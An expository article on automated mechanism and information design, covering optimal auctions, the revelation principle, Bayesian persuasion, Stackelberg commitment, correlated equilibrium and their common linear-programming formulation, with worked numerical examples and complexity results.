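# Automated mechanism and information design: computing optimal auctions and signalling schemes

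## The design problem: auctions, signals and commitment

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction, such as an auction, an election or a divorce settlement. The participants act in their own interest and know things the designer does not, above all what they want. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the field from Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 to 1973 and places its classical theorems between 1961 and 1981. In information design, a younger branch, the designer takes the rules as fixed and decides what the participants learn before they act. In automated mechanism design, a computer searches for the best rules for a particular case, given a description of who might take part and the designer's goal. Researchers have since applied this approach to information design.

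The smallest possible auction, with one seller and one buyer, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### One seller, one buyer

A seller has an item and no use for it, and a single buyer would pay at most v for it. Only the buyer knows v; economists call such private information the buyer's *type*. The seller knows the probability distribution of v, called the *prior*, which here is uniform on [0,1]. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps the buyer's report to a payment and a probability that the buyer gets the item.

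The obvious mechanism is to post a price p. The seller makes a sale whenever v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so expected revenue (revenue averaged over the prior) is p(1 − p). Its derivative is 1 − 2p, so the best price is 1/2 and the seller earns 1/4 on average. For a general prior F, expected revenue is p(1 − F(p)), and Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, calls the price that maximises it the monopoly price.

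The item is worth 1/2 to the buyer on average, and the seller collects only half of that, 1/4. Buyers keep 1/8 on average. The remaining 1/8 is lost because buyers with values below 1/2 do not buy the item, even though they would have enjoyed it and the seller has no use for it. A seller who wanted to maximise total welfare would set the price to zero, which is optimal whatever the value of v. No single price maximises revenue for every v. For example, a price of 0.3 earns more than a price of 0.6 from a buyer with value 0.4, but less from a buyer with value 0.7. The revenue problem therefore needs a prior.

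No mechanism earns more than the best posted price. Suppose the seller asks the buyer to report v and decides everything from the answer. If two winning answers led to different prices, the buyer would always give the one with the lower price, so every winning answer must lead to the same price. The seller also cannot charge a buyer who gets nothing, because the buyer can always walk away. The mechanism is therefore a posted price. As Roughgarden points out, a mechanism that uses lotteries amounts to choosing a posted price at random. Its expected revenue is an average of the revenues from those prices, none of which exceeds 1/4, so it cannot exceed 1/4 either.

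### Several bidders

An auction with two or more bidders is a *game*, in which each player picks a strategy and everyone's payoff depends on all the strategies picked. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well for a player as any other, given the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. When players have private types and average over the types they cannot see, the equilibrium is called a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*.

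In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently from the uniform prior. If the rival bids half their value, a bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value v has an expected gain of 2b(v − b). This is largest at b = v/2, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value. Neither bidder bids truthfully, because a bidder who bid their full value would gain nothing by winning.

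In the second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so bidding their true value is best whatever the others bid. A mechanism in which truthful reporting is best for each bidder whatever the others report is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC), or strategy-proof. *Bayesian incentive compatible* (BIC) is the weaker property that truthful reporting is best on average over the others' types, if they too are truthful. A DSIC mechanism needs no assumption about what bidders believe about one another, whereas truthful reporting may not be best in a BIC mechanism if those beliefs are wrong. With a single buyer, the two properties are equivalent because there are no other types to average over.

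The other constraint is the participation constraint. A mechanism is *individually rational* (IR) if no truthful bidder is worse off for taking part. Without this constraint, maximizing revenue would be meaningless because the designer could charge bidders without limit. Sandholm, in *Automated Mechanism Design*, distinguishes *ex interim* IR, where bidders decide whether to join knowing only their own type, from the stricter *ex post* IR, where they would still join after learning everyone's types.

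### The revelation principle

The designer can choose among many auction formats, with multiple rounds, rising prices, sealed bids or entry fees, and would have to work out the equilibrium of each. The revelation principle avoids this problem because any outcome the designer can reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism, the designer can also reach in a truthful equilibrium of a *direct* mechanism, in which players only report their types.

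The proof starts with any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, put an "interface layer" between the players and the mechanism. Each player reports a type to the layer, which then makes the moves that a player of that type makes in the equilibrium. If a player of type t could gain by reporting another type t′, that player could also have gained in the original mechanism by moving as t′ does, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. So nobody gains by lying, and when everyone reports truthfully the outcomes are the same as before. The new mechanism is DSIC if the original strategies were best against anything the others might do, and BIC if they formed a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

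In the first-price auction above, the layer halves each report and submits the result as a bid. Reporting one's value is now an equilibrium, but the mechanism is only BIC. A bidder with value 0.8 who learned that the rival had reported 0.2 would do better to report slightly more than 0.2 and pay slightly more than 0.1.

Allan Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits several authors with independently extending it to Bayesian equilibrium by the end of that decade. The principle matters for computation because optimising over all direct mechanisms is, in the Academy's phrase, "a well-defined mathematical task". Roger Myerson made the same point more broadly in a lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) site, where he said that the equilibria of all possible games essentially coincide with the incentive-compatible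 mechanisms. Instead of inventing auction formats, the designer can look for a function from reports to outcomes and payments, subject to the constraints that nobody gains by lying or by not taking part.

Under the principle, truth-telling is an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one. In a second-price auction for two bidders with values up to 1, another equilibrium is for one to bid 1 and the other to bid 0 regardless of their values, so the item may go to the bidder who values it less. Researchers who optimise over direct mechanisms normally assume that players settle on the truthful equilibrium. The BIC half of the proof also requires the designer to know the prior, since otherwise the layer could not work out the equilibrium moves.

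### Changing what players believe

A designer can influence decisions through information as well as through outcomes and payments. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, contrast the tangible tools of persuasion (goods, services and money) with an informational advantage, where one party knows something relevant to another's decision. The informed party can then use a *signalling scheme*, a rule fixed in advance for which message to send in each state of the world.

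The one-buyer example can also show this lever if the buyer does not know v before the purchase and the seller controls what the buyer finds out, say through an inspection or a trial version. Suppose the price stays at 0.6. A buyer who learns v exactly buys with probability 0.4, so the seller earns 0.24. A buyer who learns nothing expects the item to be worth 0.5 and never buys. Now suppose the seller reveals only whether v is at least 0.2. If it is, the buyer's expected value is the midpoint of 0.2 and 1, which is 0.6, just enough to justify the purchase. This happens with probability 0.8, so revenue is 0.48, twice what full disclosure brings at the same price and under the same rules of sale.

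The good news in this scheme works as a recommendation to buy, and the buyer follows it because buying is optimal given what the news implies. The *obedience constraint* is the requirement that a player who receives a recommendation does best to follow it. It is tight here because the buyer would refuse at any threshold below 0.2. Information design also has a revelation principle. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, observe that any message leads a player to some action, so the designer can replace each message with a recommendation of that action and lose nothing. In an earlier lecture, *Static Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) compare the two design problems. In mechanism design one fixes the information, designs the rules, and lets each player's actions be their types, whereas in information design one fixes the rules, designs the information, and lets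 each player's types be their actions.

Mechanism design and information design also share a mathematical symmetry. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, study a seller with a given stock of goods of varying quality. They express expected revenue in terms of two functions, one describing buyers' beliefs about their values and the other describing which buyers get which quality. Revenue is linear in each function when the other is held fixed. A seller who chooses both always does best to leave buyers with incomplete information about their values.

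Both levers depend on *commitment*. A buyer who turns down a price of 1/2 has revealed a value below 1/2, and the seller would now like to offer 1/4. Buyers who foresee this will wait, and the original price no longer earns an expected 1/4. Similarly, a seller who has promised to recommend the item only when v is at least 0.2 will be tempted to recommend an item worth 0.1. If buyers expect that, the recommendation is uninformative and they refuse to pay 0.6. Bergemann and Morris therefore have the designer fix the rule before the state of the world is realised. Without this, the situation is what game theorists call cheap talk. Such commitment also matters outside sales, where a player may gain by binding themselves to a strategy that others observe (a Stackelberg strategy), or a mediator may coordinate players through private recommendations (a correlated equilibrium).

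Real designers may not be able to bind themselves. Dughmi and Xu mention the standard defence, that a sender in a long relationship protects their credibility and so behaves as if committed. The 2016 lecture calls the commitment assumption "iffy" in many applications of both mechanism and information design. It also describes a use for the theory that needs no actual designer. An analyst who does not know what bidders know can compute the worst information structure for revenue, which gives a lower bound on revenue under any information structure.

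### Linear programs and their duals

A *linear program* asks for the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Lecture notes from the University of Washington use this one:

maximise x₁ + 2x₂, subject to x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2, 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The point x₁ = 5/4, x₂ = 1/4 satisfies every constraint and gives x₁ + 2x₂ = 7/4. Adding half of the first inequality to a quarter of the second gives x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 + 3/4 = 7/4, so no admissible point can do better. The weights 1/2 and 1/4 are therefore enough to prove that 7/4 is the maximum. Other weights can give valid but looser bounds. For example, 2/3 and 1/3 prove only that the maximum is at most 7/3.

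The search for the best weights is itself a linear program, the *dual* of the original, or *primal*, program. If the primal is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the dual is to minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. For any x admissible in the first and any y admissible in the second,

c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b.

The first step uses x ≥ 0 and the dual constraints, and the last uses y ≥ 0 and the primal constraints. This is weak duality, and it holds for every feasible dual solution, optimal or not. Course notes from Princeton University describe any feasible dual solution as a proof of an upper bound. They add that when the primal has a finite optimum, the two optimal values are equal, so some dual solution always proves a tight bound.

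Design problems with finitely many types can be written as linear programs if mechanisms may randomise, because expected revenue and the truthfulness and participation constraints are then linear in the unknown probabilities and payments. A feasible dual solution is a *dual certificate*, a proof that no admissible mechanism earns more than a stated amount. If a computer returns a mechanism that earns 0.249 and a certificate that none can earn more than 0.251, the mechanism is within 0.002 of the best possible, and anyone can check this by arithmetic without trusting the software.

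### Designing for one case at a time

Until 2002, researchers usually obtained mechanisms by proving theorems about whole classes of situations. This produced few results, and those came with conditions. The best-known general mechanism, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, extends the second-price auction to many kinds of outcome, but it maximises welfare, not revenue. Myerson's optimal auction maximises revenue for a single item. Most of these mechanisms also rely on the assumptions that money can change hands and that each player is risk neutral and cares only about their own payments.

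Conitzer and Sandholm proposed computing a mechanism for each specific setting instead of deriving a general one by theorem. The input is a list of possible outcomes, the players, each player's possible types with their probabilities and utilities, and an objective. The output is the truthful mechanism that scores highest on that objective. They saw three advantages. The method works where the classical assumptions fail, as in votes where payments are not possible. It can beat a general mechanism because it uses what the designer knows about the particular players. It can also get around impossibility theorems. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for example, implies that with three or more possible outcomes, every non-dictatorial voting rule gives someone a reason to lie under some preferences. A designer who knows that those preferences will not occur can still use such a rule.

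Sandholm illustrates the approach with a divorcing couple who own a painting. Each spouse is strongly attached to it with probability 0.2 and weakly attached with probability 0.8. A strongly attached spouse values owning it at 100 and sharing it, in a museum, at 50, while a weakly attached spouse values these at 2 and 1. Either would lose 10 if the arbitrator burned it. The arbitrator wants to maximize total utility and cannot use payments or lotteries. Under the DSIC requirement, the program gives the painting to the husband whatever anyone reports, for an average total of 21.6. Under BIC, the couple share the painting if both report weak attachment, a spouse gets it if only that spouse reports strong attachment, and the arbitrator burns it if both report strong attachment. The average total rises to about 32.5, against 37.3 for an arbitrator who could see the types directly.

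The burning deters spouses from exaggerating their attachment. A weakly attached spouse who tells the truth has an expected utility of 0.8. Claiming strong attachment would lower it to −0.4, because the spouse would get the painting, worth 2, with probability 0.8 and see it burned with probability 0.2. This deterrent works only on average. A spouse who knew that the other would report weak attachment would exaggerate, so the DSIC requirement rules this mechanism out.

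A human arbitrator would be unlikely to draft that rule, and the example shows the method's drawbacks as well as its benefits. The solver returns a table of outcomes with no explanation, so a person has to work out the reasons for its form. If a probability changes from 0.2 to 0.3, one must solve the problem again, whereas the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism needs no probabilities. The method described in 2002 also needs a finite list of types, so a designer facing a continuous range of values has to approximate it with a grid, as a later chapter also titled *Automated Mechanism Design* acknowledges.

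Optimal mechanisms can also be hard to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mechanism without lotteries or payments is NP-complete even for two players, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Allowing lotteries turns the problem into a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of types and outcomes, but only for a fixed number of players. The program grows quickly as players are added because the mechanism must specify an outcome for every combination of reports, and ten bidders with ten possible types each can produce ten billion combinations.

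## Commitment, correlated equilibrium and mechanism design as one problem

A seller who announces an auction and a sender who announces a signalling scheme both commit to a rule and let others respond. The simplest case is a two-player game with no private types, payments or messages, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds. Adding or removing a few constraints turns the linear program that solves this game into the program for a correlated equilibrium, a signalling scheme or an auction.

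### Why a player gains by committing

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) works through a game in which one player picks a row, U or D, and the other picks a column, L or R. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the row player picks U, which pays them one more than D in either column. The column player expects this and picks L, so the row player gets 1. The row player would prefer (D, R), which pays them 2, but a non-binding promise to play D does not help, because the column player knows that the row player would gain 1 by breaking it.

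Now suppose the row player makes a binding choice that the column player sees before moving. Economists call this a Stackelberg model, with a *leader* and a *follower*. Their standard example is a firm that fixes its output before its competitor does. If the leader commits to D, the follower's best response is R and the leader gets 2.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays U with probability q and D otherwise, the follower gets q from L and 1 − q from R, so prefers R when q is below 1/2. Against R the leader earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, which rises with q. Setting q = 0.49 gives 2.49, and q = 0.499 gives 2.499. At q = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays R but only 0.5 if the follower plays L.

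An indifferent follower is usually assumed to pick whatever suits the leader. Without this convention the game has no best commitment, because the leader can improve on any q below 1/2 by raising it slightly, while q = 1/2 itself may give the leader much less. With it, half and half is the leader's *Stackelberg mixed strategy*, worth 2.5. The convention matters little here, since a leader who distrusts it can play q = 0.49 and lose only 0.01. The seller in the persuasion example relied on the same kind of tie. In some games no small adjustment helps. For example, if two columns give the follower the same payoff in every row, the leader cannot make one of them strictly better.

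The follower must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a fair coin and showed the result before the follower moved, the follower would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 1.5. Security patrols fit this requirement well, because an attacker can watch a site for weeks and learn how often guards appear at each entrance without learning where they will be tomorrow. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) mentions two such applications, the placement of checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and the assignment of air marshals to flights. But an attacker may be able to observe some parts of a defence and not others, and *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) addresses this case.

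Committing to a single action can hurt a player, as announcing Rock does in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but committing to the best mixed strategy cannot. If the leader commits to their own part of any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, every action the follower was using is still a best response. A follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour will choose whichever best response the leader prefers, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader gets exactly the equilibrium payoff, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Committing to play Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each therefore does not lower the leader's expected payoff.

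### One linear program for each response

Searching a grid of mixed strategies for the best commitment is impractical. With ten rows and probabilities in steps of 1/100, the grid contains about 4.3 trillion strategies, and the best of them may still not be optimal.

Conitzer and Sandholm published a much better method in 2006. It starts from the observation that the follower can always respond with a single action. The computer takes each follower action in turn, supposes that the follower will play it, and finds the best mixed strategy for the leader among those that make it a best response. Let p(s₁) be the probability of the leader's action s₁, and let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs of leader and follower. For a chosen response s₂*, the program is:

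maximise Σ p(s₁) u₁(s₁, s₂*)

subject to Σ p(s₁) u₂(s₁, s₂*) ≥ Σ p(s₁) u₂(s₁, s₂) for every other action s₂,

where each sum runs over s₁ and the p(s₁) are non-negative and add up to 1.

The example has two programs, one for each follower response. For L, the leader maximises p(U) subject to p(U) ≥ p(D), which gives 1, with all the weight on U. For R, the leader maximises 3p(U) + 2p(D) subject to p(D) ≥ p(U), which gives 2.5. The leader takes the larger value. If a follower action is never a best response, its program has no solution, but at least one program always has one. The work grows in proportion to the number of follower actions, and each program has one unknown per leader action.

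### A single program, and why one recommendation is enough

Conitzer and Korzhyk merged these programs into one. Its unknowns are the probabilities p(s₁, s₂) of each pair of actions:

maximise Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₁(s₁, s₂) over all pairs

subject to Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₂(s₁, s₂′) for every s₂ and every alternative s₂′, with both sums over s₁,

and again the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

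The merged program can be read as a scheme in which the leader announces a distribution over pairs of actions, draws a pair (s₁, s₂) from it, plays s₁ and privately recommends s₂ to the follower. Dividing both sides of each inequality by the total probability of recommending s₂ turns the weights into the follower's beliefs about the leader's action after hearing that recommendation, so the inequalities are obedience constraints.

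In the example, the program maximises p(U,L) + 3p(U,R) + 2p(D,R) subject to p(U,L) ≥ p(D,L) and p(D,R) ≥ p(U,R). Putting probability 1/2 on each of (U,R) and (D,R) gives 2.5. To prove that this is optimal, add half of the non-negative quantity p(D,R) − p(U,R) to the objective. The sum is p(U,L) + 2.5p(U,R) + 2.5p(D,R), which is at most 2.5 because the probabilities add up to 1. The weight of 1/2 on the second obedience constraint is a dual certificate.

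Against a single follower, the leader gains nothing from the merged program's ability to send different recommendations on different occasions. Take any solution that recommends several actions. For each recommended action s₂, let t be the total probability of recommending it and v the part of the leader's expected payoff that comes from those occasions. Then v/t is the leader's average payoff when s₂ is recommended, and the overall payoff is the average of these ratios weighted by t. Now pick the action with the highest ratio, divide its probabilities by its t, and set all other probabilities to zero. The probabilities again sum to 1. The obedience constraints for the chosen action involve only its own probabilities, so both sides are multiplied by 1/t and the constraints still hold. The constraints for the other actions become 0 ≥ 0. The leader now earns the highest ratio, which is at least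 the original payoff.

So some optimal solution always sends the same recommendation, which gives the follower no information, and the leader is committing to a mixed strategy. Setting the other probabilities to zero reduces the merged program to the earlier one-response program, which proves that the merged program gives the right answer.

Conitzer and Korzhyk also compared the running times of the two methods on 50 games from each of sixteen standard families, with 50 actions per player. The single program was usually faster, except on random zero-sum games, perhaps because a solver given the whole problem can discard unpromising responses early. Preliminary tests on larger games suggested that the separate programs may scale better, which Conitzer and Korzhyk suspect is due to the single program's memory use.

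### Correlated equilibrium as the same program with more constraints

Robert Aumann introduced *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. A *mediator* draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their own action. No player commits to an action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow the recommendation when the others do.

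A game that Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, adapts from Aumann shows what a mediator can add.

| | x₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| y₁ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (x₁, x₂), (y₁, y₂), and one in which both players randomise equally and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. If the players toss a coin in public and play (x₁, x₂) on heads and (y₁, y₂) on tails, each has an expected payoff of 3. Both would do better at (y₁, x₂), where each gets 4, but if player 1 were sure that player 2 would play x₂, player 1 would switch to x₁ and get 5.

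A mediator can get the players to play (y₁, x₂) part of the time by telling each player only their own action. Suppose the mediator picks each of (x₁, x₂), (y₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) with probability 1/3. Player 1, on hearing y₁, thinks x₂ and y₂ equally likely. Obeying gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and switching to x₁ gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so player 1 has no reason to switch. On hearing x₁, player 1 knows that player 2 has heard x₂, and so prefers to obey. The same holds for player 2 by symmetry. Each player expects 10/3, or about 3.33.

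No correlated equilibrium gives the two players a higher total, and Myerson proves it by adjusting the payoffs. The binding constraints are that player 1 must not gain by playing x₁ when told to play y₁, and that player 2 must not gain by playing y₂ when told to play x₂. Myerson adds to player 1's payoff from y₁ two-thirds of its advantage over x₁, which is negative if x₁ would have given more, and does the same for player 2's payoff from x₂ relative to y₂. The adjusted payoffs, which he calls virtual utilities, add up to 20/3 in each of the three cells the mediator uses and to 0 in the fourth. In any correlated equilibrium the adjustments average zero or more, because they are multiples of obedience constraints. The true total therefore never exceeds 20/3, an average of 10/3 per player, and the two-thirds weights are again a dual certificate.

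For two players, the inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium are

Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₁(s₁′, s₂) for every s₁ and s₁′, with the sums over s₂,

Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ Σ p(s₁, s₂) u₂(s₁, s₂′) for every s₂ and s₂′, with the sums over s₁.

The lower line is the follower's obedience constraint from the commitment program. Conitzer and Korzhyk's program is therefore the program for finding the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, with the leader's own obedience constraints removed. Those constraints are unnecessary because a committed leader cannot disobey.

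Removing constraints from a maximisation problem cannot lower its optimum, so commitment is never worse for the leader than the best correlated equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had already proved this directly in 2010, but comparing the two programs shortens the proof to one line. The result also covers every Nash equilibrium, since each is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' draws are independent.

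The gain from commitment can be large or zero. In Conitzer's game, the row player's constraint on a recommendation to play D is 2p(D,R) ≥ p(D,L) + 3p(D,R), which holds only if both probabilities are zero. The follower's constraint then rules out (U,R) as well, so the only correlated equilibrium is (U,L), which gives the row player 1, compared with 2.5 under commitment. In Aumann's game, player 1 can commit to x₁ and get 5, but they also get 5 in the equilibrium (x₁, x₂). The follower gets 1 there and may well prefer the mediator.

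The same method works when several players commit jointly. We remove the obedience constraints of everyone in the coalition and maximise, say, the sum of their payoffs. But members may do better by leaving. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2019), in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower*, let each leader in turn either join the commitment or drop out and become a follower, with a separate distribution fixed in advance for each sequence of departures. An agreement is stable if no leader gains by dropping out. Stable agreements always exist, because the leaders can choose one correlated equilibrium and keep using it whoever leaves, so no one gains by leaving.

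### Two followers, and a use for secrets

Private recommendations can help the leader once there are two or more followers. Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate this with a refuge manager, a lion and a wildlife photographer. The manager can go to either of two open spots, A or B. The lion can go to A, B or a hiding place, C. The photographer can go to A or B, or stay at home, D.

The manager gets 1 if the lion comes out into the open and 2 if the lion is also at the manager's spot. The lion gets 1, or 0 if anyone else is in the same place. The photographer gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 for staying at home, and 0 for going out and missing the lion.

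In the optimal scheme the manager tosses a coin to choose between A and B, goes there, privately sends the lion to the other spot, and always tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion meets nobody and gets 1, its highest possible payoff. The photographer knows the lion is equally likely to be at A or B, so going to either spot gives an expected payoff of 2 × 1/2 = 1, no better than staying at home. The manager gets 1 every time.

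The manager cannot do better. The lion can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by hiding, so it will not obey any scheme that ever puts it in the same place as a person, and this rules out every outcome worth 2 to the manager. The manager also cannot use uneven odds, because the photographer would then go to the more likely spot.

The manager does worse without private messages. If the manager mixes between A and B, both spots are risky for the lion, so it hides. If the manager commits to A, the lion is drawn to B, but it can use B at most half the time before the photographer goes there too, so the manager gets at most 1/2. In a correlated equilibrium, where the manager is not committed, the manager gets 0, because a manager who knew that the lion was at the other spot would walk over to study it, and so the lion never comes out. Commitment therefore raises the manager's value from 0 to 1/2,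 and adding private messages raises it to 1.

This case uses the same single program, with obedience constraints for every player except the leader. How much correlation matters depends on the game. Conitzer and Korzhyk solved 50 games from each of eleven families, with ten actions per player. In three-player games with random payoffs, the leader's recommendations to different followers were statistically independent in only 16 per cent of the solutions. With four players, this fell to 2 per cent. The recommendations were always independent in games where everyone's payoff depends on the group's lowest effort.

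### Adding what the players know

So far the leader has known everyone's payoffs, but a mechanism designer does not and has to ask the players. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, gives a single model in which players have private types, which they may misreport, and take private actions, which the designer can recommend but not enforce. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) uses the economists' terms *adverse selection* for the problem of getting people to share information honestly and *moral hazard* for the problem of getting them to act as the plan requires.

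The designer acts as a mediator who collects a confidential type report from each player and then recommends an action to each. The revelation principle extends to this setting because the mediator can simulate the players' lies and disobedience. The designer can therefore restrict the search to plans under which honesty and obedience together form an equilibrium.

The constraints must rule out lying and disobeying in combination, as well as each separately. Suppose a foundation pays research grants in advance. Keen researchers value fieldwork at 1, and reluctant ones would pay 8 to avoid it. Anyone who reports being keen gets 6 and is advised to do the fieldwork, and anyone who reports being reluctant gets nothing and is advised to stay at home. An honest keen researcher does better to obey, getting 7 rather than 6. A reluctant one who lies and then obeys gets 6 − 8 = −2, which is worse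 than the 0 from honesty. But a reluctant researcher who lies and then stays at home keeps the 6. Once this combination is also ruled out, the foundation must pay both types the same unless it can make payment depend on the work.

The program is short when there is only one player, called the agent. The agent has type θ with probability f(θ) and takes an action a, and the designer makes a decision x. The mechanism π(x, a | θ) is the probability that the designer chooses x and recommends a when the agent reports θ. The designer's payoff is U and the agent's is V.

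maximise Σ f(θ) π(x, a | θ) U(x, a, θ) over all θ, x and a

subject to, for every true type θ and every report θ′,

Σₐ Σₓ π(x, a | θ) V(x, a, θ) ≥ Σₐ maxₐ′ Σₓ π(x, a | θ′) V(x, a′, θ),

and for each θ the probabilities π(x, a | θ) are non-negative and add up to 1.

The left side is the payoff from honesty and obedience. The right side is the payoff when the agent reports θ′, hears the recommendation a, updates beliefs about x, and takes the best action a′. Setting θ′ = θ gives the obedience constraint alone, and setting a′ = a gives the truth-telling constraint alone. The maximum is not linear, but the program becomes linear if we replace it with a variable for each combination of θ, θ′ and a, and require that variable to be at least as large as the payoff from every a′. With several players, each has constraints of this kind, averaged over the others' types and actions.

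Myerson's lecture contains an example with types but no hidden actions. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at 20 or 100, each with probability 1/2. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A mediator might recommend a price halfway between the two reports, but a seller with value 0 would then expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 from honesty and 0.5 × 90 = 45 from claiming 80. The mediator therefore has to make lying less attractive. In the best plan that treats the two sides alike, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 100 trade at 50. If the values are 0 and 20, they trade at 20 with probability 5/6, and if the values are 80 and 100, they trade at 80 with probability 5/6. A seller with value 0 now expects 33.33 from either honesty or lying, but a worthwhile trade fails to happen with probability 1/12.

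The plan depends on the buyer and seller reporting separately and confidentially, as the refuge manager's scheme depended on secrecy. A seller with value 0 who learned that the buyer had reported 100 would expect 5/6 × 80, or about 67, from lying but only 50 from reporting honestly.

### The special cases side by side

Each of the design problems comes from the truth-and-obedience program by removing something.

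| Problem | Private types | Hidden actions | What the designer decides | Constraints that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal auction | Bidders' values | None | Who gets each item, and the payments | Truth, plus participation |
| Optimal correlated equilibrium | None | Every player's move | Only the recommendations | Obedience of every player |
| Stackelberg commitment | None | The followers' moves | The leader's own move | Obedience of the followers |
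| Signalling | None | The receivers' choices | Only the recommendations, after seeing the state | Obedience, with the prior fixing the probability of each state |
| Contract | The agent's ability or costs | The agent's effort | A payment for each result | Truth and obedience together, plus participation |

In an auction there is no action to recommend, so a and a′ drop out and the constraint becomes the ordinary truthfulness constraint, Σₓ π(x | θ) V(x, θ) ≥ Σₓ π(x | θ′) V(x, θ). One can add participation as an extra constraint or treat staying in the auction as an action that the bidder must be willing to take.

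If instead each player has only one possible type, the players have nothing to report. Each maximum on the right is at least as large as the payoff from obeying, so the inequality can hold only if obeying is best after every recommendation. These conditions are the obedience inequalities of the earlier programs. With several players and no decision x, they define the correlated equilibria, so Myerson describes an incentive-compatible mechanism as a generalisation of Aumann's concept.

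Signalling is the commitment program with one more set of constraints. The rows are now states of the world, and the sender observes the row instead of choosing it. For each row s₁, the probabilities p(s₁, s₂) must sum over s₂ to the prior probability of s₁. In Conitzer's game, suppose that U and D are states with prior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A receiver who learns nothing plays L, and the sender gets 0.7. A receiver who learns the state plays L in U and R in D, and the sender gets 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The sender's best scheme always recommends R in D and recommends it with probability 3/7 in U. On hearing R, the receiver thinks the two states equally likely and is willing to obey. The sender gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.9.

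Here the sender needs two different recommendations. The proof that one is enough under commitment moves all the probability onto the most profitable recommendation. That step fails here because it would change the row totals, which the prior fixes. If the sender could also choose the prior, they would make the two states equally likely, always recommend R and earn 2.5, as in the commitment problem.

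### What a computer can solve

Finding the best Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, for example the one with the largest total payoff, is NP-hard. Finding any Nash equilibrium at all is PPAD-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The best correlated equilibrium and the best commitment against one known follower can both be found by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the players randomise independently, so the probability of a pair of actions is a product of two unknowns and the constraints are not linear.

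With several followers, tractability depends on how they behave after the leader commits. If they follow private recommendations, the single program still applies and remains polynomial in the size of the payoff table, although the table grows exponentially with the number of players. If they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, finding the best one for the leader is NP-hard. Castiglioni and colleagues note that models of this second kind are usually intractable even when the number of followers is fixed.

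Private types make the leader's problem harder. When the leader faces one follower of unknown type, it must commit to one mixed strategy for all types. Instead of solving one program for each response, it must now solve one for each combination of responses across types. With ten types and five actions there are 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that this problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP. Researchers have instead written it as a program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, which can take exponential time to solve but is often manageable in practice.

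Myerson's finite program avoids this difficulty because the mechanism may treat each reported type differently, and the program's size grows only with the product of the numbers of types, actions and decisions. But many designers choose from a continuum, such as a leader's mixed strategies, a contract's possible payments or the beliefs a signal can induce. In *Generalized Principal-Agency*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) extended the program to designers whose options form any convex set, for the case where the agent sees the designer's decision before acting. They showed that the optimum can be computed in time polynomial in the number of types, the number of actions and the dimension of the set.

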